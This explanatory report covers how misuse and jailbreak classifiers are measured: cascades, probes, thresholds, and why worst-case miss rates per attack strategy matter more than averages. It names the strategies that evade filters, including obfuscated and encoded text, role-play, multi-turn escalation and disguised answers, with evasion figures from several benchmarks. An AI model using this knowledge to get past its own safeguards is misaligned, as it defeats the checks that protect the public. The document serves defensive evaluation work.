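# Reporting the error rates of AI misuse and jailbreak classifiers by attack strategy and by worst case

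## What misuse classifiers do and how their errors are counted

Misuse classifiers are models that read exchanges between a user and an AI system and flag requests or answers that would assist serious harm. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, use them mainly to prevent help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These safeguard classifiers, or "filters", supplement the refusals that developers train into the model. Training alone leaves a model open to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make it give help that its safeguards should prevent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives that weakness as the reason for putting a separate monitor around Google's Gemini models.

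Filters let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones. Developers publish figures on both kinds of error, but the figures are hard to interpret without knowing which part of the system they describe.

### Where the classifiers sit

An input classifier reads the user's prompt and can block it before the model writes anything, but it has only the prompt to judge from. An output classifier reads the answer, usually while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway through. Anthropic's earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers, used one of each. It is named after its "constitution", a written set of rules on permitted and forbidden content that guides how Anthropic generates the training examples.

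The two filters worked separately, which left a gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past them with several methods, including answers that looked harmless without the question. Anthropic replaced the filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in batches as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. This classifier held up better against human attackers but used about 50% more compute than the two filters, because a larger model had to read every answer.

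A probe can check text for misuse with far less computation than a second language model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a very small classifier trained to recognise misuse in those numbers. Because the model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

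Developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of the model, according to an overview of safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. Probes can also fail on kinds of input that were missing from their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained an existing design on short prompts, and it missed 88% of harmful requests buried in very long ones. Their redesigned probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3%. A probe can work at any point in the exchange. The Google DeepMind probes in that paper read only the prompt, while Anthropic's run throughout the answer.

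A developer building a filter that reads text can either instruct a general language model to act as judge or train a dedicated one. Instructions are quick to write and easy to change, but running a large judge on every message is slow. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* lists two limitations of a model that classifies content by reasoning from a written policy: it can take a lot of time and computing, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform it.

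### What follows a flag

Better filters take more compute, so developers tend to use filters in sequence. A lightweight filter checks everything and sends what it flags to a stronger one, rather than triggering a refusal immediately. Cunningham and colleagues tested this approach on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A probe checked all exchanges and escalated about 5.5% of them to a second classifier. The system then used a combination of the two scores to flag 0.05% of traffic for refusal, which was less than 1% of the escalated exchanges.

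Kramár and colleagues let the first stage decide more on its own. Their probe clears a request if it scores below a lower threshold and flags it if it scores above an upper one. Only the requests in between go to a Gemini model prompted to judge them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a third arrangement. A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests of a model it releases. A fast topical classifier first checks whether a message concerns a guarded area (biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity). If it does, a slower "safety reasoner" classifies the answer against a list of threats and blocks it if it counts as high-risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds filters on the model's activations that pause the answer midway while a separate check determines whether to resume or block it.

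After a block, developers may also close the session, send the content to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, contact law enforcement, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than filters, but they are slow and have to look at private conversations. OpenAI also reviews whole accounts that cross a risk threshold, and can then put them on stricter settings or ban them.

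Suppose that the first stage of a chain can only escalate requests and only the second can block them. A harmful request that the first stage clears never reaches the second, so misses add up. If the first stage clears 5% of harmful requests and the second clears 10% of those it receives, the chain misses 5% + (95% × 10%) = 14.5%. The chain blocks a harmless request only if both stages flag it, so the false alarm rates multiply. If the first stage escalates 5% of harmless requests and the second blocks 1% of those, the chain blocks only 0.05%. Developers can therefore let the first stage escalate many harmless requests. In an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues chose a first threshold that caught the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collection but sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage. An error rate quoted for "the classifier" could belong to one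 stage or to the whole chain, and in the example above the first stage's false alarm rate is a hundred times the chain's.

### Counting the errors

Trained classifiers and probes usually produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. To measure such a filter, a tester runs it on items already labelled harmful or harmless and counts how many of each it flags. The invented numbers below show one filter at three thresholds, tested on 200 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests.

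| Threshold | Harmful: flagged | Harmful: missed | Harmless: flagged | Harmless: passed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 140 | 60 | 10 | 9,990 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 100 | 9,900 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 190 | 10 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 5% | 10% |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through. At the middle threshold, it is 40 of 200, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 80%, so recall and miss rate always add up to 100%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. The choice of threshold determines both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, and the chosen threshold is called the filter's operating point.

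The miss rate drops from 30% to 5% down the table because the filter flags more requests of both sorts, and false alarms rise a hundredfold. The filter is no better at telling the two sorts apart. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting, since a developer could reach a miss rate of zero by flagging every request.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can make most flags mistaken. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The middle setting catches 80 of the harmful requests and flags about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be mistaken.

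Kramár and colleagues build this concern into their choice of threshold. They take the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on data kept apart from the final test. The average gives the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and a miss rate a weight of 5. The false alarm rate on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, has a weight of only 2 because the researchers accept an occasional flag there. These weights are a judgement about what matters, and another developer could reasonably choose others.

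Their results show how a miss rate can mislead. One of the sixteen classifiers they compared looked like the best on misses alone. It missed none of the attacks hidden in very long prompts and only 4% of a set of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. But it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which would make it useless in a product. The probe they selected for further work flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts and 11% of the harmless conversations, but missed about eleven times as many of the disguised attacks.

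One way to compare filters fairly is to fix either the false alarm rate or the rate of missed attacks and compare the other. Cunningham and colleagues set each of their probes and classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, then counted how many attacks got past. The false alarm rate still depends on which harmless items are in the test. Two of their systems with the same 0.1% setting on WildChat flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. Their probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biologist might get more false alarms from it than the WildChat figure suggests.

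### From the filter's misses to the system's failures

A request that slips past the filter still has to get a useful answer out of the model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the whole system, model and filters together, gives the harmful help. If the filter misses 20% of attacks and the model itself refuses half of those missed, the system fails on 10%:

attack success rate = share missed by the filter × share of those that the model answers = 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

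The second factor concerns only the attacks that the filter missed, so a tester cannot measure it by testing the model alone. Suppose the model without any filter refuses half of all the attacks in a test. If it refuses half of the attacks that the filter catches and half of those that the filter misses, the system again fails on 10% of attacks. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the model, the system fails on 20%, and the model's refusals prevent no failures. If no attack gets past both, the system fails on none.

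How much protection the layers give together depends largely on whether they fail on the same inputs. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Cunningham and colleagues found that, on a collection of jailbreak attempts, scores from a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two classifiers.

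An attack that gets past every layer of defense can still make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks, similar to ones that had beaten Anthropic's older filters, to a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A human or machine grader has to decide whether a degraded answer still counts as harmful help, and that grader makes errors too.

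A published document can report several of these figures. In one set of tests, OpenAI attacked Astra without its production classifiers, and the model refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts. The remaining 8.5% is the model's own failure rate on those prompts, not the classifiers' miss rate or the product's attack success rate.

The same system card reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Failures to refuse therefore roughly halved, while false alarms rose from 1% to almost 5%. These figures cover the whole system, so on their own they don't show how much of the change came from the filters and how much from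 the model.

### Who reads the figures

Developers are the first readers of these error rates. OpenAI says its leadership drew on an internal report about Astra's safeguards when deciding that they were sufficient for a public launch. Outside evaluators need to know which layer an error rate describes to say where the weakness lies, and the private firms that attacked Astra before release received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages. Regulators, who have less direct access, have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

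Customers mostly encounter false alarms. With GPT-6.2, the successor to Astra, OpenAI tightened its default restrictions on higher-risk cybersecurity requests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company acknowledges that this limits some legitimate research on vulnerabilities and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

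A single miss rate is convenient for any of these readers, but it has to be calculated from results on different sets of prompts. At one threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of prompts made with publicly known jailbreaks, 3.0% of attacks in very long prompts, 8.6% of plain short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of disguised attacks. The simple average of the five rates is about 17%. Some of these sets differ in strategy, meaning a kind of attack that someone can apply to many different harmful requests. A developer in this position has to decide whether to report the 17% or a separate rate for each strategy, with the 42% named as the worst.

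## Why an average can mislead when attackers choose their method

Combining five miss rates into one requires deciding how much each should count. The 17% average for Google DeepMind's probe counts all five test sets equally. Pooling the prompts and dividing all misses by all prompts also depends on a choice, because the largest set then counts most and someone decided how large to make it.

### The weights in an average

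Either way, the average miss rate M is a weighted mean of the rates for the separate strategies:

M = Σ q_s × m_s

Here m_s is the miss rate for strategy s, q_s is that strategy's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The filter and its threshold determine m_s. In a pooled average, q_s is the share of the test's prompts that use strategy s, so whoever builds the test sets it by choosing how many prompts of each kind to include. The example below uses an invented filter tested on 1,000 harmful prompts across five strategies.

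| Strategy | Prompts | Missed | Miss rate (m) | Weight (q) | Contribution to the average (q × m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 4 | 1% | 0.40 | 0.4% |
| B | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.30 | 0.3% |
| C | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.20 | 0.4% |
| D | 80 | 4 | 5% | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| E | 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.02 | 1.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | | 1.00 | 3.0% |

The average miss rate of 3.0% applies to an attacker who picks strategies in the same proportions as the test's author. An attacker who picked among the five with equal probability would get 16.8% of requests past the filter, and one who used only E, the strategy with the highest miss rate, would get 75% past it. No mix of strategies would get more than 75% past it, because a weighted mean can't be higher than the highest rate in it.

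Half of the misses come from the 2% of prompts that use E. Without those prompts, the same filter would have missed 15 of 980, or 1.5%.

The average limits how high the miss rate can be on the larger strategies. Even if all 30 misses had fallen in A, its miss rate would have been 30 of 400, or 7.5%. In general, m_s can't exceed M / q_s. For E that limit is 3% / 2%, or 150%, so its miss rate could be anything up to 100%. A reader who sees only a low average can rule out a serious weakness against the strategies that make up most of the test, but not against the small ones.

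Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) explain in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* how they weighted the three families of jailbreak in their benchmark, BELLS. The benchmark contains 3,557 "narrative" prompts, which put a harmful request inside a story or role; 548 "syntactic" ones, which alter the text itself; and 60 "generative" ones, which another model has rewritten. To keep the largest family from dominating, they mixed weighting by size with equal weighting, which gave weights of about 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11 respectively. A detector that caught everything except the generative attacks would have a miss rate of 1.4% if weighted by size, 11% with their weights and 33% with equal weights. Their compromise is sensible, but it doesn't reflect how often real attackers use each family.

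### The argument from attacker choice

Test authors choose weights for balance or convenience, while attackers choose whatever works. The case for looking at the highest miss rates instead of the average rests on four claims:

1. Attackers choose their strategy.
2. A filter's miss rate differs widely from one strategy to another.
3. Attackers can find a strategy that the filter often misses, or learn of one from others.
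4. A single success, or a single method that works again and again, can do severe harm.

If all four hold, the danger depends on the filter's highest miss rates, so a developer can lower the average without lowering the danger. Suppose the developer of the invented filter removes all seven misses in A and B. The average falls from 3.0% to 2.3%, but an attacker who uses E gets through as often as before. Removing seven of the misses in E instead also lowers the average to 2.3%, but it cuts that attacker's success rate from 75% to 40%.

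Attackers choose their methods when they try to beat a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty on an early version of Anthropic's filters that offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants tried role-play, gradual escalation and encoded text, among other methods. In the most successful reports, participants mostly reworded questions until they looked harmless, or drew out very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader. They did not use the well-known jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. The researchers concluded that attackers tend to target the weakest component, which here seemed to be the grading.

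The claim is weaker for casual misuse. Someone who types a harmful request in plain words and gives up after a refusal hasn't really chosen a strategy, so the relevant figure is the miss rate on plain requests.

### How far miss rates differ between strategies

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 published attacks on nine language models, using 160 forbidden questions from 16 categories. It then repeated the attacks with eight defences, most of them filters, first one at a time and then all together. A language model judged whether each answer counted as a success.

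Their table of results with defences covers 16 of the attacks. All eight defences together cut the simple average of the success rates from 51% to 7%, but the highest rate fell only from 87% to 36%. The attack that had succeeded 87% of the time never succeeded against all eight defences, and neither did six others. Another attack still succeeded 36% of the time, down from 63%, so an attacker who switched to it would have got through on more than a third of attempts.

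These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested include Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also overstate the danger from severe misuse, because many of the questions were mild enough that the models answered them without a jailbreak. Plain questions succeeded 3% of the time when they were about illegal activities but 94% of the time when they were about disclosing the use of AI. Chu and colleagues measured how often attacks got past the defences and how often they succeeded, but not how many harmless requests eight defences running at once would block.

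BELLS tests the detectors without a model behind them. In January and February 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues ran five specialised products and six general language models on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak prompts. They asked the general models to label each prompt as harmful or harmless. LLM Guard, one of the specialised products, caught about 80% of harmful jailbreak prompts under the researchers' weights. (The two detection columns in the paper's main results table appear to be swapped, judging by the separate rates for each category of harm.) Yet according to the team's blog post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, LLM Guard caught none of the prompts that used certain simple text encodings. Under the same weights, a detector that missed the entire syntactic family and caught everything else would still score 81%.

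LLM Guard also caught almost none of the harmful requests written in plain words. According to the blog post, some of these products recognise the form of a jailbreak rather than its content, and will flag a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it comes in a jailbreak template. Their high detection rates on familiar strategies are therefore a poor predictor of their rates on unfamiliar ones.

Newer detectors have the same problem with a different kind of attack. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 19 systems on 13 jailbreak techniques, combined into nine groups of roughly equal size. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prompted to act as a detector, missed 15.6% of the harmful prompts overall. It missed between 3.5% and 11.2% in eight of the groups, but 88.4% in the ninth, a kind of text obfuscation. Seventeen of the 19 systems missed more than half of that group. The other two caught 90%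 and 100% of it, but also flagged 88% and 100% of harmless prompts obfuscated in the same way, so they were of little use against it.

Ranking classifiers by their worst case instead of their average can reverse the order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher overall miss rate than GPT-5.2 (24.2% against 15.6%) but a lower miss rate in its worst group (55.6% against 88.4%). Part of that advantage came from flagging more prompts in general, including harmless ones. In the obfuscated group, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged a third of the harmless prompts, while GPT-5.2 flagged none.

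Waibl and colleagues measured miss rates, not attack success rates, and the two could differ widely for this group. If a capable model can't read a disguised request when it acts as the detector, the model behind the filter may not be able to read it either. The strategy the filter misses most often could then be nearly useless to an attacker, and only a test of the whole system would show whether it is.

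Neither version of BELLS covers the filters that frontier developers train for their own models, because outsiders can't run those filters separately. The best evidence on them comes from the developers. The Google DeepMind probe's rates range from 2.4% to 42%, which suggests that the spread is smaller than among commercial products but still large. The claim that miss rates vary widely is the best supported of the four.

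### Finding the weak strategy, or hearing of it

An attacker doesn't have to know in advance which strategy works. If someone tries A, B, C, D and E in turn on the same request, the chance that one or more gets through is between 75% (E's rate alone) and 84% (the sum of the five rates). This attacker wastes at most four tries before reaching E.

That holds only if nothing happens after a block. If the developer closes the account at the first flag, an attacker who picks a strategy blindly gets one try per account and succeeds 16.8% of the time. Real attackers also have far more than five strategies to search through, and the effort this takes depends on their skill and the feedback they get. Anthropic noted in its February 2025 announcement of Constitutional Classifiers that participants in a public trial learned from an automatic grader whether their answers were good enough. A real attacker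 would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slower and harder.

Attackers may be able to use jailbreaks that others have already found. Chu and colleagues took three of their attacks from a website where users voted for the best jailbreaks, and Mariaccia and colleagues cite earlier research that collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from real use and identified 131 communities behind them. But developers can read the same websites, and all three popular prompts fell to a success rate of zero when Chu and colleagues ran all eight defences together. The attacks that still worked best write new, natural-sounding prompts for each question instead of reusing a known template.

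What an attacker learns about one filter may not apply to another. In BELLS-O, one of Meta's small Prompt Guard detectors caught 69% of prompts that relied on psychological manipulation and none that used encoded text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 72% of the manipulation prompts and 99.5% of the encoded ones. Switching from manipulation to encoded text would therefore help an attacker evade the Prompt Guard detector but make Claude more likely to catch them.

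A skilled, persistent or well-connected attacker can probably find an attack strategy that a filter handles poorly, but a novice working alone probably can't unless someone shares a method that still works. A developer who relies on novices not knowing such a method therefore also relies on nobody publishing one.

### Whether one success is enough

For weapons that take many steps to make, a single harmful answer may achieve little. Sharma and colleagues list three conditions for AI to give a non-expert serious help with such weapons. The AI must reliably give accurate information, because a non-expert can't check it. It must help with the vast majority of the separate questions that come up. Its answers must also be detailed and specific, not general knowledge. This is why Anthropic's researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain.

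It is therefore too strong to say that one success can do severe harm in these cases, but one reusable method can. If anything, the need for many answers makes the average more misleading. Suppose a process takes three questions, the attacker has one try at each, and the outcomes are independent. An attacker using E has a 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, chance of getting all three requests past the filter. For an attacker with the average 3% chance on each question, the chance is about 1 in 37,000. The attacker using E is 25 times as likely to succeed on one question, and more than 15,000 times as likely to succeed on all three.

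These assumptions are crude, because people try again after a refusal, and success on one question may make success on the next more or less likely. A 75% rate could also mean that E always works on three quarters of the questions and never on the rest, so a process that needed an answer to any of the rest would fail. Sharma and colleagues found large differences between questions. Only four reports in their bug bounty included a substantive answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 included one to the easiest.

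Other harms may need only one answer, such as a working piece of malicious code. Still others, such as harassment or petty fraud, do limited damage each time and become serious when they happen often. The argument from attacker choice is weakest for this last group.

### What speaks for averages

The total harm that gets past a filter depends on each strategy's number of attempts (n_s), miss rate (m_s) and average harm per successful attempt (h_s).

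expected harm = Σ n_s × m_s × h_s

If every success does about the same harm, h_s is constant, and total harm is proportional to the overall miss rate weighted by real traffic. Suppose the filter in the table receives 100,000 harmful requests, of which 100 use E and the rest are split among A to D in the same proportions as in the test. It misses about 1,530 requests from A to D and 75 from E. For harms that add up with volume, E accounts for less than 5% of the damage, so the developer should spend most of the effort on the ordinary strategies. E becomes the bigger problem only if a success with it does more than about 20 times as much harm as a success with the others, which is plausible for weapons development but unlikely for spam.

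For high-volume harms, then, an average is defensible if it is weighted by traffic. The 3.0% in the table uses the test author's weights; weighted by the traffic just described, it would be 1.6%. A developer can't simply take the right weights from the filter's own records, because these contain mainly the attacks it caught and so underrepresent the strategies it misses most often. If real attacks had the same mix as the table, E would make up 2% of the attacks but only 5 of the 970 flags, or 0.5%.

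None of these benchmarks measures how much real misuse is unsophisticated, and Waibl and colleagues state that theirs contains no real deployment traffic. People who defend averages often assume that most misuse is unsophisticated, which is plausible. Even if they are right, an average is not much help in judging the most severe harms, because a small number of capable people could account for most of the danger. The mix of attacks can also change quickly once a working method becomes widely known.

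Averages also have the statistical advantage of a larger sample. The 3.0% is based on 1,000 prompts and E's 75% on only 20, so E's true rate could be quite different. This is a good reason to test E with more prompts, but folding E into the average does not remove the uncertainty, because half of the average's misses come from E.

The average is more useful in regression tests, which check whether a new version of a filter does worse than the old one on the same prompts. The weights in the average stay fixed, so a rise is a quick sign that the filter has become worse. A fall is less reassuring because the worst rate can still rise. If a new version fixed all seven misses in A and B but missed every prompt in E, the average would improve from 3.0% to 2.8% while the worst rate went from 75% to 100%.

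In BELLS-O, the average and worst detection rates moved in opposite directions between GPT-5.2 and the later GPT-5.4, but a team that looked only at the average would have seen no change worth reporting. Overall detection fell from 84.4% to 83.4%, which is within the margin of error. Detection of the obfuscated group almost doubled, from 11.6% to 21.3%, while detection in each of the other eight groups fell by one to four points.

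A strategy that the classifier often misses may be hard to find, which reduces the danger because fewer people will ever use it. The difficulty doesn't change how often those people succeed. How much it reduces the danger depends on how many capable attackers there are and whether they share what they find, and a miss rate doesn't measure either.

### Anthropic's 4.4%

Anthropic's best-known result from 2025 is an average of this kind. The company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without Constitutional Classifiers. According to Anthropic's announcement, 86% of the jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic has since replaced that system with Constitutional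 Classifiers++.

The result is strong as a before-and-after comparison because the prompts and their weights were the same in both conditions, so the roughly 20-fold drop must come from the classifiers. The prompts were also demanding. Sharma and colleagues built them by combining known jailbreaks, attacks from Anthropic's own testing and ways of transforming text, and removed any that failed even on a model without safety training. The result covers 5,681 attempts that used techniques that had not been used to augment the classifiers' training data.

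The 4.4% average doesn't show whether the remaining successes were spread over all the techniques or concentrated in a few. Any technique that made up less than 4.4% of the prompts could have succeeded every time without pushing the average higher. The researchers also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in total, within limits on false alarms, so a rare technique would have had little effect on the thresholds or the average. Sharma and colleagues report that no single transformation got answers to all ten test questions, but one could still have got answers to nine.

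The measured rate of harmful help varied greatly with the mix of prompts. On a random tenth of the prompts from the bug bounty, a model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers gave harmful help 14% of the time, compared with 86% on the synthetic prompts. The two tests also differed in their questions and grading, and the researchers suspect that bounty participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters. Still, a reader who saw only the first number would think the unprotected model much harder to misuse than a reader who saw only the second.

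With the early classifiers in place, the success rate on the same bounty prompts was 0.5%. But nine of the reports that participants submitted had substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, by the same standard of half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The 0.5% covers everything participants tried, including their failures, while the reports contain only the results they chose to submit. Some of those nine probably scored well because of weaknesses in the grading, so they don't prove that the filters failed that often. They do show how much the results of selected attacks can differ from those of the average attempt.

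Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which announced the replacement system, reports that further testing found the first generation still vulnerable to the disguised answers mentioned earlier and to attacks that split harmful content into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic had already included attacks designed to evade classifiers in the synthetic test, and the average was still 4.4%.

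## How attacks are divided into strategies

Before replacing an average like this with a rate for each strategy, a developer must decide which attacks count as the same strategy. Suppose a filter misses 20 of 100 role-play prompts, made up of 2 of the 50 set in a novel and 18 of the 50 set in a workplace. If role-play had the highest miss rate of any strategy, splitting it in two raises the highest rate from 20% to 36%, even though neither the filter nor the prompts have changed.

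### How finely to divide

A strategy's miss rate is a weighted mean of the rates for its parts, so at least one part has a rate as high as the whole. Splitting a strategy can therefore raise the worst-strategy rate but can't lower it, and merging strategies can't raise it. The worst rate equals the average if the tester puts every attack into one strategy, and it is 100% if every prompt counts as its own strategy and the filter misses at least one.

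Even a meaningless split tends to raise the worst rate. If the tester divided the 100 role-play prompts into halves at random, the worse half would have a miss rate of about 23% on average, because misses rarely divide evenly. A random split as lopsided as 2 misses in one half and 18 in the other would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The difference between novels and workplaces is therefore probably real, unless the tester tried many other splits before choosing this one.

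A real difference belongs in the list of strategies if attackers can exploit it. They can choose a workplace setting as easily as a novel, so the 36% describes an option open to them. They have less choice over the subject of the request, because someone who wants help with malware gains nothing from a filter's weakness on chemistry. *Proprietary problems* (2026), a report on commercial models from Cisco, which sells AI security products, ranks attack procedures and types of harmful content separately. It finds that failures on single prompts cluster in a few of each.

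Worst-strategy rates are hard to compare when they come from different lists of strategies. A developer who tests five broad strategies will tend to look safer than one who tests fifty narrow ones, even if their filters are equally good. The lists in the previous section's benchmarks range from three families in BELLS to 17 attacks in *JailbreakRadar*. A developer who has to publish a worst rate also has a reason to merge strategies, since merging can lower that rate. Testers can guard against this by settling the list before they see any results.

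### Techniques, combinations and variants

Attacks often combine several techniques, which makes them harder to sort. The most detailed scheme for handling this comes from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists 67 elementary techniques, called "primitives", in four groups.

| Group | Techniques | Role in an attack |
|---|---|---|
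| Core strategies | 23 | Carry the harmful request and can work as an attack on their own |
| Augmentations | 21 | Strengthen an attack without carrying the request, for example by giving the model a persona |
| Transformations | 17 | Change the form of the content, for example by encoding text or turning it into an image |
| Follow-ups | 6 | Fixed messages sent after the model's first answer |

Two or more techniques used together make a "composite". A composite becomes a "variant" once the tester has settled every detail, such as which format a structured document uses. Testers run and score the variants.

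Each of the 21 augmentations can be present or absent, so every core strategy has 2^21, or about 2.1 million, possible combinations. With 23 core strategies, that makes about 48 million variants, before adding any transformation or follow-up and without ruling out techniques that don't fit together. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants at over 10^8, even with at most one transformation in each. They tested 1,500 of them, of which 1,000 were assembled at random and 500 were specified by an experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to test them.

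A tester could report a worst rate for the four groups, the 67 techniques or the individual variants, and would get a different figure each time. Most of these classes overlap. If a variant uses a core strategy, two augmentations and a transformation, its success counts towards the rates of all four techniques. Only the core strategies divide the variants without overlap, because each variant has exactly one.

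Rates for core strategies can still hide a serious weakness. The random pool contains about 43 variants of each core strategy. Suppose one core strategy succeeds 90% of the time with a particular addition and never without it, and 2 of its 43 variants include the addition. Its overall success rate is then about 4%, although an attacker who knew to include the addition would succeed 90% of the time.

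### Attributing a success to one technique

When an attack that combines several techniques succeeds, the developer needs to know which of them made the difference. Timm and colleagues calculate a "marginal lift" for each technique:

marginal lift of P = success rate of variants with P − success rate of variants without P

They measure lift on the randomly assembled variants. In attacks designed by experts, good techniques tend to occur together, so a useless technique that always accompanied a strong one would also appear to work. Random assembly largely removes this problem. The results fit the red-teamer's choices. The five techniques the red-teamer used far more often than chance all had positive lift, while five the red-teamer left out had negligible or negative lift.

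Marginal lift is harder to interpret when techniques depend on each other. The invented success rates below are for two techniques that work only in combination.

| | Without Q | With Q |
|---|---|---|
| Without P | 2% | 2% |
| With P | 2% | 42% |

If half of the variants contain P and half contain Q, independently of each other, variants with P succeed 22% of the time and variants without it 2% of the time. P therefore has a lift of 20 percentage points, and so does Q. Neither adds anything alone, but a reader might conclude from the lifts that each adds 20 points by itself.

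Lift also depends on how often the other technique appears in the test. If only one variant in ten contains Q, P's lift falls to 4 points, even though P is just as useful to an attacker who knows about Q and includes it every time. Lift could easily be understated in this way in FAR.AI's random pool, where each variant has at most one of 17 transformations. If these are equally common, each appears in at most one variant in 17, so an augmentation that added 40 points with only one of them would have a lift of at most 2.4 points. A technique that helps in some combinations and hurts in others could have a lift of zero.

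A tester can measure the interaction directly by checking how much more P adds when Q is present. In the table, P adds 40 points with Q and none without it, so the interaction is 40 points. But 67 techniques form 2,211 pairs, some of which are rare or impossible in a random sample, and an attack may depend on three techniques at once.

A technique's lift can also vary across models and domains. Timm and colleagues found three techniques that raised success rates consistently and three whose effects were mixed. They attacked complete systems through the developers' programming interfaces, so a reader can't tell from a high lift whether the filter or the model's own refusals failed. Lift can help a developer decide what to fix first, but it is a poor substitute for the success rate of the worst combination.

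### Prompts, conversations and accounts

The list of strategies also depends on what the tester counts as one attack. Tests of single prompts can't include gradual escalation, in which a user moves towards a harmful request over several messages. Anthropic's guidance on safety testing, *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), raises concerns about tests that stop after a single prompt. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

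According to Business Standard, Anthropic's example is a user who gradually presents a romance scam as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal the user's intention. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and react to each answer, then failing the tested model if any of its responses is inappropriate.

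That rule suits a model, or a filter that has to block every harmful answer. A filter that alerts human reviewers has an easier task, because one flag anywhere in the conversation may be enough. Suppose a filter misses half of all harmful requests, each independently of the others, and a test contains 100 conversations with five harmful requests each. At least one harmful request gets past the filter in about 97 conversations, but only about 3 pass without a flag. The filter's miss rate is 50% per request, and either 97% or 3% per conversation, depending on the rule. If it instead missed every harmful request in half of the conversations and none in the rest, all three rates would be 50%.

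Anthropic already counts whole conversations in some of its monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its own responses. On Claude Fable 5, with a false alarm rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The remaining 22% and 6% are conversations that only the stronger classifier flagged, so they exclude any harmful conversation that both missed.

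The length of a conversation also matters, because a longer one gives the system more chances to fail. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, reports separate attack success rates for dialogues of one, three, five and seven turns, with 1,300 dialogues at each length. A single rate for "multi-turn attacks" on a misuse filter would likewise be hard to interpret without the number of turns.

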